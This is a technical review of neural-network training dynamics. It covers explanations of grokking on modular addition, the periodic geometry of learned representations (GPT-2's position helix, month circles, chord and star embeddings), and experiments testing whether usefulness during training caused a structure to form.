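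Chughtai and colleagues found the same phases on other mathematical groups, although the phases partly overlapped. Barez and colleagues point out as a limit of the method that researchers derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and its timing varies a lot between setups. In *ExPLAIND* (2025), a transformer learning addition modulo 113 fitted its training data by about step 800 and reached 100% test accuracy at step 1,939.

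Cleanup can cause a long delay even in a model that has no features to learn. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the right output is x₁, and x₂ is zero in every training example. The training loss doesn't depend on w₂, so only weight decay changes w₂. If the decay is 0.01 and the weights start at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 3, gradient flow brings w₁ close to 1 within about five units of time, but w₂ takes 340 units to fall below 0.1. Until then, the model makes large errors on new inputs with a nonzero x₂. Doubling the decay halves the delay, and starting w₂ at 0.1 removes it.

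Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove in *To Grok Grokking* that grokking occurs in linear regression with weight decay. They bound the delay in terms of the training settings and show that tuning those settings can eliminate it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds that leftover nuisance terms can hold back test accuracy even after the model has nearly learned the right coefficient.

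This explains why cleanup is slow, but the Fourier circuit itself also took about 8,000 steps to form. Circuit efficiency can explain why the network eventually relies on that circuit, but not why the circuit takes so long to develop.

### Fitting the data with fixed features

One possible reason is that the network can fit its training data almost without changing its features. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, start from an approximation that holds while the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀:

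f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀).

The slopes at the starting weights act as fixed features here, and training only changes how the network combines them. The network therefore behaves like a kernel machine with a fixed measure of similarity. Researchers call this the lazy or kernel regime, and call training "rich" when the features also change.

Kumar and colleagues control laziness by subtracting the network's starting output and multiplying the difference by a constant α. The earlier two-weight model then outputs α(uv − u₀v₀)x. If both weights start at 1 and the right output is x, uv must grow by 1/α. Each weight ends at 1.41 when α = 1 and at 1.005 when α = 100. With α = 100, the slopes therefore change by only half a percent, and the model stays lazy. Large starting weights have a similar effect, because a small relative change in them is enough to fit the data.

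Kumar and colleagues' main example is a network that learns the square of one combination of its inputs. With D inputs, a network that keeps its starting features needs on the order of D² examples, while one that adapts its features can learn from far fewer. Between these two dataset sizes, the network can generalize only if its features change. In a lazy run, the test loss first rose while the network was fitting the square with linear functions, and fell only once the weights had turned toward the right combination. They used plain gradient descent without weight decay.

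Lowering α shortened the delay and eventually removed it, and the same happened on handwritten digits and on the transformer that Nanda's group had studied. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) lists other ways to leave the lazy regime that have the same effect, including larger targets and smaller starting weights. It treats grokking as a case of poor initialization.

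### Why fixed features fail at modular addition

Lazy training sometimes generalizes well, so its failure here needs an explanation. Mohamadi and colleagues derive one from the one-hot inputs. These make the numbers interchangeable labels for a freshly initialized network, so it should learn a table with scrambled labels as well as the real one. To generalize on the real table, a lazy network would therefore have to generalize on every scrambled table too, using a measure of similarity fixed before training. Its predictions are weighted sums of similarities to the training examples, and such sums can't approximate so many different tables.

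They prove that such a learner must see at least a fixed fraction of the table, however large p is. With less data, it can still fit its training examples perfectly, but its expected squared error is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. In the rich regime, the fraction that their theorem requires shrinks as p grows.

The result concerns squared error, and a network can have a large squared error while still ranking the right answer first. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for accuracy. (It is consistent with the success of the kernel machine that received inputs transformed by a circulant matrix, since that transformation reveals which numbers are neighbors.)

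In measurements during training, the kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed a great deal. This happened both in networks with one hidden layer and in a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW. The theory doesn't cover AdamW, so the transformer result is only suggestive.

Smaller starting weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy, but the network then took longer to generalize. The delay between fitting the training data and generalizing disappeared because the network fit the training data later. A method said to "eliminate grokking" may therefore not make a network generalize any sooner.

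### A switch between two biases

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, calculate how long the lazy regime lasts when the starting weights are large and weight decay is small. Let α now be the factor that scales up the starting weights. While the network is lazy, the direction of its weights barely changes and decay shrinks their size to about αe^(−λt). The regime ends when this size is no longer large, at a time of about

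t = ln(α)/λ.

For α = 100 and λ = 0.01, that is 460 units of time. Halving the decay λ or raising α to 10,000 doubles it. Lyu and colleagues prove that the switch becomes sharp on this time scale as α grows. Slightly before the switch, the network makes the same predictions as a maximum-margin classifier built on the starting features. Slightly after it, the weights reach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin the network itself can achieve.

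Their experiment on addition modulo 97 trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons on 40% of the addition table. The network fitted its training pairs within a million steps and generalized after about ten million. Larger starting weights delayed generalization. Stronger weight decay made it happen sooner, until the decay was strong enough to prevent the network from fitting the data. The proofs require smooth activation functions, so they don't strictly cover this network.

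The same theory predicts that training can also destroy generalization. Lyu and colleagues built a classification task on which the early solution generalizes and the late one does not. Test accuracy first reached 100%, then fell to nearly 50%, about the level of guessing, after much longer training. They call this "misgrokking". It is strong evidence against the idea that long training generally tends to find the useful solution. The late phase favors solutions with a large margin for a given weight norm, and on modular addition such solutions happen to generalize.

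### When rounding errors stop training

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, asked why many networks never generalize without weight decay. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower the cross-entropy loss just by making all its scores larger. If there are 113 possible answers and the right one scores 5 higher than each of the others, the loss is 0.56. Doubling every score reduces the loss to 0.005 without changing any prediction.

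In many networks that already classify the training data correctly, scaling up the weights lowers the loss without changing any predictions. Prieto and colleagues call this naive loss minimization. After their networks had fitted the training data, the updates to the output layer became closely aligned with this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9.

As the scores grow, rounding eventually causes errors in the loss, which the computer calculates by adding up an exponential for each answer. If the right answer's score leads each of the others by 22, the other 112 terms total about 0.00000003 of the largest term, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds them away. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the right answer's score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. With 64-bit arithmetic, it happens at a lead of about 42. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*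 (2026) distinguishes this absorption of small terms from underflow, in which a number is too small for the computer to store.

Networks trained without weight decay on larger parts of the table for addition modulo 113 began to generalize, then stopped when collapse set in. They stopped later with 64-bit arithmetic. With 40% of the table, collapse came before the networks made any progress on the test pairs. Setting the gradient for the right answer to zero also stopped generalization, which supports the view that collapse causes the stop.

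Two further interventions separate the collapse from the delay. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. Networks that had been stuck at chance then grokked without weight decay, but still after a delay. The second, ⊥Grad, removes the part of each gradient that only rescales the weights:

∇⊥L = ∇L − (θ·∇L / θ·θ) θ.

With this change, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial phase of overfitting.

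The delay also disappeared when Prieto and colleagues replaced the one-hot inputs with random 14-digit binary codes, which make memorization harder. Training and test accuracy then rose together, so modular addition alone doesn't produce grokking.

### Is weight decay necessary?

Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or some other regularization, and many early explanations gave decay a central role. But the run by Power's group with the million-step wait used Adam without any weight decay. The results without decay look inconsistent until one compares the setups:

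| Run without weight decay | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues: transformer, half of the table | Cross-entropy | Generalized near step 1,000,000 |
| Nanda and colleagues: transformer, 30% of the table | Cross-entropy | Did not generalize |
| Kumar and colleagues: one hidden layer, 90% of the table | Squared error | Generalized late |
| Lyu and colleagues: one hidden layer, 40% of the table | Cross-entropy, with larger steps as the loss fell | Generalized extremely slowly |
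| Prieto and colleagues: two hidden layers, 40% of the table | Cross-entropy | Stayed at chance |
| The same network with StableMax | Modified cross-entropy | Generalized late |

Softmax collapse explains much of this pattern. Squared error has no such problem, because scores that overshoot their targets raise the loss. More data makes memorizing harder and postpones the collapse, which may be why Power's network succeeded where Nanda's failed, although the two setups differ in other ways too. (Networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize without decay in the squared-error settings that Prieto's group tried, so numerical errors can't be the whole story.)

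Even with accurate arithmetic, weight decay strongly affects when generalization happens. In the run by Lyu and colleagues, which used no weight decay, test accuracy rose gradually between times of about 10^100 and 10^10,000, where time is the sum of the learning rates. Grokking therefore doesn't require weight decay in general, but ordinary cross-entropy training often needs it to generalize within a practical number of steps.

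A falling weight norm isn't necessary for delayed generalization either. *Omnigrok* (2022) proposed that overfitting solutions lie at large norms, so a network must shrink its weights before it can generalize. Lyu and colleagues object that in many networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant scales all the scores equally, so the same predictions are possible at any norm. In the runs by Kumar's group and in those with StableMax, the norm rose while the networks generalized.

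### Which accounts conflict

Several of these accounts describe different parts of one process. The symmetry argument by Mohamadi's group explains why the first solution fails, Lyu's calculation gives the time when weight decay ends the lazy regime, and Nanda's measures track the growth of the circuit in one network. The frequency race describes how single frequencies come to dominate once features can change. Softmax collapse can stop this process partway.

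The accounts disagree about what makes the wait long. Kumar and colleagues attribute it to lazy starting conditions, and Prieto and colleagues to the growth of the scores after fitting. Changing α doesn't separate these causes in a network trained with cross-entropy, because α affects both laziness and the size of the scores. ⊥Grad is more informative because it removes the delay without changing the starting weights or the output scale. This suggests that a lazy start isn't enough to cause a long wait on modular addition. Kumar's explanation still stands for the squared-error runs, because rescaling can't keep reducing the loss there.

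The linear regression result by Xu and colleagues shows another limit of the lazy-to-rich account. A linear model has fixed features and can never leave the lazy regime, yet it can grok. Similar accuracy curves can therefore have different causes. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reviews the rival theories and concludes that nobody has yet proposed a unified explanation.

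Researchers still disagree about the early phase of training on modular addition. He et al. describe memorization as a disturbed version of the frequency race, followed by two stages of generalization in which weight decay removes noise and sharpens the frequencies. This implies that features change while the network memorizes, but Mohamadi et al. found almost no change in the kernel before the network fit the training data. The two groups used different networks and starting weights, so they may both be right about their own runs. Tracking the kernel and each neuron's frequencies in the same run would show whether they are.

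## Why positions and months form helices and circles

Modular addition is periodic, so it isn't very surprising that networks learn periodic features for it. But language models also learn such features from ordinary text. GPT-2 processes up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The embedding for each position is a list of 768 numbers that the model adds to the embedding of the token there. After training, these position embeddings form a helix. A human designer might instead have used one of the 768 entries as a counter, which would put all the position embeddings on a straight line.

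### The shape of learned positions

The helix appears when we plot the position embeddings along the three directions in which they vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). In the smallest GPT-2, these directions account for 90% of the variance. The first and last positions lie off the curve. Eight of nine GPT-2 models have a clear helix, including five that Stanford researchers trained on a different dataset. The helix is much fainter in GPT-2 XL, the largest. The Stanford helices are shakier than OpenAI's and have more loops.

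In *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2021) found a related pattern in BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, four families of language models that read text in both directions. For every pair of positions, they computed the inner product of their embeddings, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. In the newer and better models, the inner product depended mostly on the distance between the two positions, and much less on where they were in the text.

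This regularity comes from training, and ALBERT models that trained for longer had more of it. BERT trained mostly on texts of 128 tokens, with texts of 512 tokens only in the last 10% of training. In most BERT models, the pattern is much clearer among the first 128 positions than among the rest, and in some versions the last 128 position embeddings look almost untrained.

A perfect helix has nearly the same property. If position i lies at (r cos wi, r sin wi, hi), the straight-line distance between positions i and j depends only on i − j. Their inner product is r² cos(w(i − j)) + h²ij. The second term comes from the rise along the axis and depends on the positions themselves, not just the difference between them.

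### What a helix makes easy

The usual functional explanation involves attention, the operation by which a token collects information from other tokens. Attention gives each earlier position j a score for the current position i. The part of this score that depends only on position has the form pᵢᵀMpⱼ, where pᵢ and pⱼ are the position embeddings and M is a learned matrix. Suppose that pᵢ = (cos wi, sin wi) and that M rotates a vector by the angle wN. The score is then

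cos(w(i − j − N)),

which is highest when j is exactly N places before i. One fixed rotation therefore finds the token N places back from anywhere in the text. For w = 10° and N = 3, the rotation is 30°. From position 20 it picks out position 17, and from position 30 it picks out position 27. From position 60, however, it scores position 21 as high as position 57, because 36 positions make a full turn. The rise of a helix can help to separate such positions.

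Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, found that GPT-2's attention depends on position in a way that fits this account. In more than 43% of its attention heads, the positional part of the score was highest at the current token for over 80% of positions. They argue that smoothly varying position vectors then give nearby tokens high scores too. These results are evidence of how attention uses position, but showing that it relies on the helix would require changing the helix and measuring the effect on attention.

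Even if GPT-2 does use rotations, other shapes would allow the same comparison. Suppose that each embedding contains i and i², so that the positions lie on a parabola. Attention can then compute the score

2ij − 2Nj − j²,

which equals −(i − j − N)² apart from terms that are the same for every j and so have no effect on attention. This score also peaks exactly N places back, and it never confuses position 21 with position 57. Relative position therefore doesn't require a helix. The parabola does need numbers that range from 1 to about a million, or very fine distinctions if they are scaled down, so weight decay or GPT-2's normalization of its activations might favor a more compact curve. That would be an optimality explanation, and it would need a proof that the helix is best.

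### From word counts to geometry

The months of the year form a circle in the activations of language models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) proves that this kind of shape follows from how often words appear near each other in text.

Their proofs concern word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one list of numbers for each word and have no further layers. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j appear close together. The theory uses the table

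Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

An entry of M is zero if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they appear together more often. For words that appear together twice as often as chance predicts, the entry is 0.67, close to the natural logarithm of 2 (0.69). In general, an entry is approximately the natural logarithm of the ratio of the actual frequency to the chance frequency.

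Karkada, Simon and colleagues had earlier shown that training word2vec is approximately gradient descent on the squared difference between M and the table of inner products of the embeddings. The best solution consists of the eigenvectors of M with the largest positive eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. Gradient descent reaches this solution with high probability, up to a rotation that leaves the shape unchanged. So in this model, unlike in most others, we know both which embeddings are optimal and that training finds them.

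The theory then assumes translation symmetry, which means that how strongly two months are associated depends only on the time between them. January and February should have about the same entry in M as November and December. Karkada and colleagues checked this on 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and found that the association falls off roughly exponentially with the interval and varies little between pairs at the same interval. Each row of the month table is therefore approximately the previous row shifted by one place, so the table's eigenvectors are Fourier waves, as for the shift matrices in modular addition.

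### A circle of four seasons

With four seasons instead of twelve months, we can do the whole calculation by hand. Suppose that a season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbors and 0.2 with the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

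Multiplying this table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for winter, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for spring, −0.8 for summer and 0 for autumn. The result is 0.8 times the original pattern, so this pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The complete set is:

| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 |
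| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 |

The first pattern gives all four seasons the same coordinate. PCA removes this coordinate because it subtracts the average embedding before it computes directions. The next two patterns are a cosine and a sine that go through one cycle per year. Scaling each of these to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue puts winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). The four seasons therefore lie on a circle in calendar order.

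The last pattern adds a third coordinate of 0.22 for winter and summer and −0.22 for spring and autumn. This bends the circle into a saddle. Months form the same saddle in word embeddings because their second-strongest wave has two cycles per year.

Symmetry determines which waves are available, but their sizes depend on how association changes with distance, so the circle may not be the most visible shape. Suppose opposite seasons had an association of 0.5 and neighboring ones only 0.2. The patterns would be the same, but the eigenvalue of the once-a-year waves would fall to 0.5 and that of the alternating pattern would rise to 1.1. The strongest direction would separate winter and summer from spring and autumn.

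For the exponential decay found in the month data, Karkada and colleagues calculate these sizes. If we rescale the year to a length of 2 and write σ for the distance over which the association decays, then for a large number of evenly spaced dates, the wave with n cycles per year has an amplitude proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

Slow waves are always taller than fast ones. When the decay is slow, the second and third waves are about one-half and one-third as tall as the first.

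The theory also covers sequences that don't wrap around, such as the years from 1700 to 2020. Their embeddings form an open curve, again made of waves, but with frequencies that don't fit a whole number of cycles into the range. The measured curves have kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that the symmetry fails there. The waves make it easy to read off a year with a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, although nobody trained the embeddings for that purpose.

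The evidence for the theory is good but incomplete. Karkada and colleagues calculated their word embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of M, so the claim that training produces them rests on the earlier result about word2vec. The simplest version of the theory also assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for real text. The theory correctly predicts the frequencies and relative heights of the waves, but usually not their absolute size. In Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, the activations for months and years have similar shapes, but the proofs don't cover models with many layers.

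### Months without other months

The circle does not come only from texts that mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the association between every pair of months to zero in their table of statistics, as if months appeared together only by chance. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they did this by editing the table. With embeddings of 1,000 numbers per word, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their embeddings came close to the deleted associations.

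The information remains in how often each month appears near other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" has the opposite pattern. Thousands of other words also have seasonal patterns, which reflect each month's place in the year. The test changed only 144 of the 625 million entries in the 25,000 × 25,000 table. An embedding with 1,000 numbers per word can't reproduce every entry, so it captures the largest patterns, and season is one of them.

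For example, suppose we set all sixteen associations between the four seasons to zero, but give each season ten helper words with the same associations the season had before. The strongest once-a-year waves still put the seasons on a circle, with a radius of 0.58 instead of 0.63. With only one helper word per season, the radius is 0.42.

Karkada and colleagues found something similar in real data, where ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. So the circle is part of a larger pattern that many words share, rather than a record of how months relate to each other in particular sentences. This may be why the circle is so robust.

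### Chords and stars

If symmetry in the data produces these shapes, other symmetries should produce other shapes. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from shifts to any finite group and to continuous symmetries such as the rotations of a sphere. Entries of the group's irreducible representations take the place of the waves. The same matrices appear in networks trained to compute group operations, but here the group only describes a regularity in the text.

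Music is the most convincing new case. There are 24 major and minor three-note chords. Transposition moves a chord up or down the scale, and inversion swaps major and minor chords. If the statistics of a piece don't change under these operations, the chord embeddings should form two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords.

Storan and colleagues counted how often chords appear near each other in 371 Bach chorales. The symmetry explained 82% of the variance in the resulting table, and none of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords explained nearly as much. In the strongest plane, the predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The chords appear around the circles in the order of the circle of fifths, which music students learn as a diagram of related keys.

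The theory also predicts how language models represent stars. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the sky. If the association between two stars depends only on the angle between them, the embeddings should consist of spherical harmonics, the equivalent of Fourier waves on a sphere. The slowest harmonics give the sphere itself, and faster ones should appear in further dimensions. Storan and colleagues found the harmonics in this order in five of seven models.

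This result is weaker evidence about the origin of the sphere than it seems. For the language models, the researchers had no table of text statistics, so they used the similarities between the activations themselves. If those similarities depend on angle, the harmonics follow mathematically, whatever caused that dependence.

The evidence from text is weaker. In four stargazing guides, the predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled labels. The researchers had picked these four from 24 astronomy books because association in them correlated with the angle in the sky, which favors a positive result. In simulations, a corpus this small typically gives about the same match even when the symmetry is exact, so corpus size could explain the weak fit.

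### Is the calendar circle there for arithmetic?

A model could use a circle of months for calendar arithmetic. For example, it could find the month five months after November by rotating November by 150° to reach April, much as the networks in earlier sections add numbers. But this use is not needed to explain why the circle exists, because the theory and the statistics predict that word2vec will also form it, and word2vec has no layers that could do the calculation.

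The circle is still useful to the word model in a narrower sense, because it lowers the training loss by capturing which words tend to appear near which months. This may well explain why the circle forms, even if its usefulness for arithmetic plays no part.

Larger models may also use the circle for arithmetic. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles for weekdays and months inside language models, and Karkada and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models use the circles for modular addition. Such an intervention can show that a circle contributes to what the model can do, which makes it a function in Cummins's sense. It can't show that the circle is there because of that contribution, as Wright's sense requires. A model can also have such a circle without calculating on it. Feucht and colleagues (2026) report that Llama, a family of language models from Meta, uses base-10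 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

Circles that look the same can also have different causes. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia. When the compressed version had 1,000 numbers, the months formed a circle. In that case, the word "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas" because the two often appear together and have similar directions.

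The month circle disappeared as the compressed list got longer, although the text was the same. The network now had enough room to give each month its own direction, at right angles to the others. Words for Roman numerals kept their ordered shape for longer. Clusters of related words also faded as the list grew, but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. They argue that this happens because sharing directions among correlated words takes a smaller weight norm than giving every word its own direction.

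The circle depends on the training objective as well as on symmetry. Word2vec's objective makes the inner products of the embeddings approximate the word statistics, so the circle should remain even in very large embeddings. An autoencoder only has to reconstruct its input, so it reflects the same statistics when space or weight norm is limited.

Prieto and colleagues contrast these circles with the ones from modular addition. In that task, each pair of numbers appears only once, so no two numbers are correlated in the data. The circle forms because the network's calculation requires the sines and cosines.

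They also trained a network to identify the direction from one US city to another. The cities' embeddings contained a map, although no pair of cities appeared more often than any other. Keeping only the map coordinates left the network 93% accurate, while removing them reduced its accuracy from 98% to 22%. Prieto and colleagues propose distinguishing the two kinds of structure by checking whether the shape matches which items occur together. For months in a language model, a match would support the statistical explanation, but calendar arithmetic could still have contributed.

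### Does the theory explain GPT-2's positions?

Unlike words, positions all co-occur equally often, because every full-length text contains each position exactly once. Position 5 appears with position 6 as often as with position 900. These counts have no pattern that could produce a helix, so if text statistics explain the shape, they must be statistics other than how often positions co-occur.

*On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) defines an ideal encoding as one in which the distance between two position embeddings equals the statistical distance between the distributions of words that appear at those positions. If this statistical distance depends only on how far apart the positions are, the best encoding consists approximately of sines and cosines.

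This result shows what encoding is optimal for an objective other than GPT-2's, which is to predict the next token. Cirrincione points out that an encoding closer to the optimal one need not give better predictions. The premise is also doubtful for GPT-2, because if training texts are cut from longer documents at arbitrary points, nearly the same mix of words appears at every position, and the distances between positions are close to zero.

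The paper's own test on BERT gives the theory little support. For short sentences from film reviews, the distances between BERT's pretrained position embeddings had a correlation of only 0.168 with the statistical distances. The result is also weak evidence against the theory, because BERT had learned its position embeddings from other texts.

The theory for historical years may be a better match, because a text, like a range of years, has two ends. Suppose that the inner product of two position embeddings decays slowly and exponentially with distance. The three strongest waves then complete about half a cycle, one cycle and one and a half cycles over the whole text. Plotted against each other, they form a short, uneven helix, because the first coordinate rises steadily while the other two go around the axis a little more than once. A helix with many loops would need two strong waves with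 the same higher frequency, which this calculation doesn't produce. The calculation also assumes that inner products depend on distance, which training has to bring about.

There is better evidence that the training data matter. Song and Zhong averaged GPT-2's activations at each position over many texts and found that the averages formed smooth, often spiral curves in most layers. The ten lowest frequencies accounted for over 99% of the pattern of similarities between positions. In a small transformer trained on sums written as a + b = c, the curves were broken up, and the ten lowest frequencies accounted for only about half of the pattern. That model also differed from GPT-2 in size, so the data may not be the only cause.

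The need to know positions doesn't explain the helix either. Cirrincione proves that a transformer without a positional signal can't tell one word order from another, but the proof doesn't cover models like GPT-2, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) shows that such models develop position information without position embeddings, because nearby positions come to have similar activations. This pattern holds for common choices of starting weights but disappears when their mean and spread are unusually large.

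Starting weights can also determine whether learned position embeddings acquire the right shape. Ito, Cocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization*, trained small transformers on a puzzle similar to Sudoku, with a 4 × 4 grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. The network received the grid as a list of 16 cells, so it had to learn from the puzzles which cells share a row or column. The researchers varied only the spread of the random numbers from which the position embeddings started:

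| Starting spread | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% |
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 38% |

All these networks fitted their training puzzles. Those that started with small position embeddings learned an arrangement close to the true grid, and the closer the match, the better they did on new puzzles. The data, architecture and objective were the same throughout, so they can't explain the difference. Ito and colleagues interpret it as the difference between rich training, which starts from small values, and lazy training, which starts from large ones.

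Their networks were tiny and didn't learn from language, so the thresholds won't carry over to GPT-2, but researchers could repeat the experiment on it. Training GPT-2 on ordinary text from several starting spreads would show whether the helix depends on a small starting spread. Training it on texts with the tokens in random order would remove any relation between distance and meaning, so if a helix still formed, the statistics of word order couldn't be its cause.

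## Testing whether usefulness caused a structure

Ablating part of a trained network shows what now depends on that part, but not why training produced it. If training produced the part because it was useful, the part would not have formed in a training run where it was useless. Researchers can't test this from the finished weights alone, so they have to change the training.

### An argument from evolutionary biology

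In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, criticizes researchers who look only at a model's final state and then tell a plausible story about what its parts are for. A part may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that never did anything. It may also have helped another part develop, or kept a better alternative from developing.

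Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes two ways ablation can mislead. Suppose a network gradually replaces an early structure with a better one, but the old one stays active and other parts learn to cancel its effects. Removing the old structure then does damage because those parts still compensate for it. In other cases, removing a structure may do no damage even though the network couldn't have reached its final solution without it. Saphra compares this to webbing that an animal's ancestors used for gliding before wings evolved.

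The prinia is an African bird, and each female's eggs have their own markings. European scientists took the markings for camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested that they help the bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. The species that such parasites prefer do have more individual markings than other birds, and egg patterns are more elaborate on continents where the parasites have a longer history. The most direct evidence comes from birds that spread to islands without parasites, where the markings fade over the generations. In that case the use disappears and the trait follows. (Strictly, this shows that the use maintains the markings, which isn't quite the same as having produced them.)

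In a later interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way. A researcher may find a neuron that is active before the model outputs French, and even get more French by increasing its activation, without learning why the model has that neuron. She illustrates the danger with image classifiers, in which some neurons respond strongly to only one class of images, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers kept these neurons from developing, even though the neurons look essential. In follow-up work, Ranadive and colleagues found that such neurons are necessary only for a short time early in training.

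Saphra grants that gradient descent isn't literally evolution, and that watching a training run can't replace an experiment. The comparison also fails in more specific ways. Gradient steps, unlike mutations, respond to local usefulness. Natural selection works on a population, but a training run has only one network, so its strategies compete inside a single set of weights. Saphra treats the continents as checkpoints in one evolutionary history, but they have separate bird populations, so they are more like separate runs of different lengths. Networks are easier to experiment on, though, because AI researchers can repeat a run from the same starting weights with a single change, while biologists have to wait for a bird to reach an island.

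### Suppressing a grammatical pattern

Some attention heads in BERT specialize in grammar. When the model fills in the missing word in "The bird builds ugly ___", one head may attend to the verb and another to the adjective. Clark and colleagues found this pattern in trained models. Voita and colleagues found that ablating the specialized heads did more damage than ablating others, which is evidence that trained models use them. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023) asked whether the model needs the pattern to learn grammar.

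Across 25 finished BERT models trained from different random seeds, they found no significant correlation between the strength of the pattern and either the loss or the grammar score, which suggested that grammar doesn't depend on the pattern. But when they followed three new models through training, the pattern appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, together with a steep drop in the loss, and the grammar score jumped right afterwards. This order fits the idea that grammar depends on the pattern, although a third change could have caused both.

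So they intervened, by adding a term to the training loss:

L = L(words) + λ Σ γ(i, j).

The sum runs over all pairs of grammatically linked words in a sentence, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight that any head places on j from i, plus the largest in the other direction. A positive λ penalizes the pattern and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

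| Training | Loss on hidden words | Language understanding (GLUE) | Grammar (BLiMP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pattern rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Pattern suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the grammar test, the model chooses which of two sentences is acceptable, so guessing would score 0.5. Suppressing the pattern throughout training lowered the model's score by 0.07 and raised its loss by 0.25. The model still did much better than guessing, so it had learned another way to handle some of the grammar.

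Suppression also made the loss begin its sharp drop much earlier than usual, at around 6,000 steps, and for a while the suppressed models had a lower loss than the ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern competes with another useful strategy, which develops faster without it. Suppressing the pattern for only the first 3,000 steps gave the lowest loss of all, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When they kept the penalty for much longer, the pattern never rose suddenly, even after they removed the penalty. Removing it in the middle of the early drop produced the worst models.

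The penalty applies to any strong attention between grammatically linked words, whatever the attention is for. So the suppressed models may have done worse because they had trouble getting information from the most relevant words, not because they lacked specialized heads.

The experiment also tests only one direction of cause and effect. It changes the pattern and measures grammar, which shows that some of the models' grammatical ability depends on the pattern having formed, but not whether the pattern formed because it was useful. The models that received a reward for the pattern are more informative about that. Early in training, strengthening the pattern improved their predictions of hidden words, as local usefulness requires. Usefulness may well have driven the pattern's initial growth, although the same reward did harm later in training.

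### Large activations and the Adam optimizer

Changing the optimizer can be more informative than adding a penalty, because it leaves the task and the loss unchanged. The layers of a transformer pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token. Each layer takes input from the list through one weight matrix and adds its result through another. Tim Dettmers reported that in large models, a few coordinates of this list have values up to 20 times as large as any other. We wouldn't expect any single coordinate to be special, because we could rotate the whole list, undo the rotation in every matrix, and get the same outputs.

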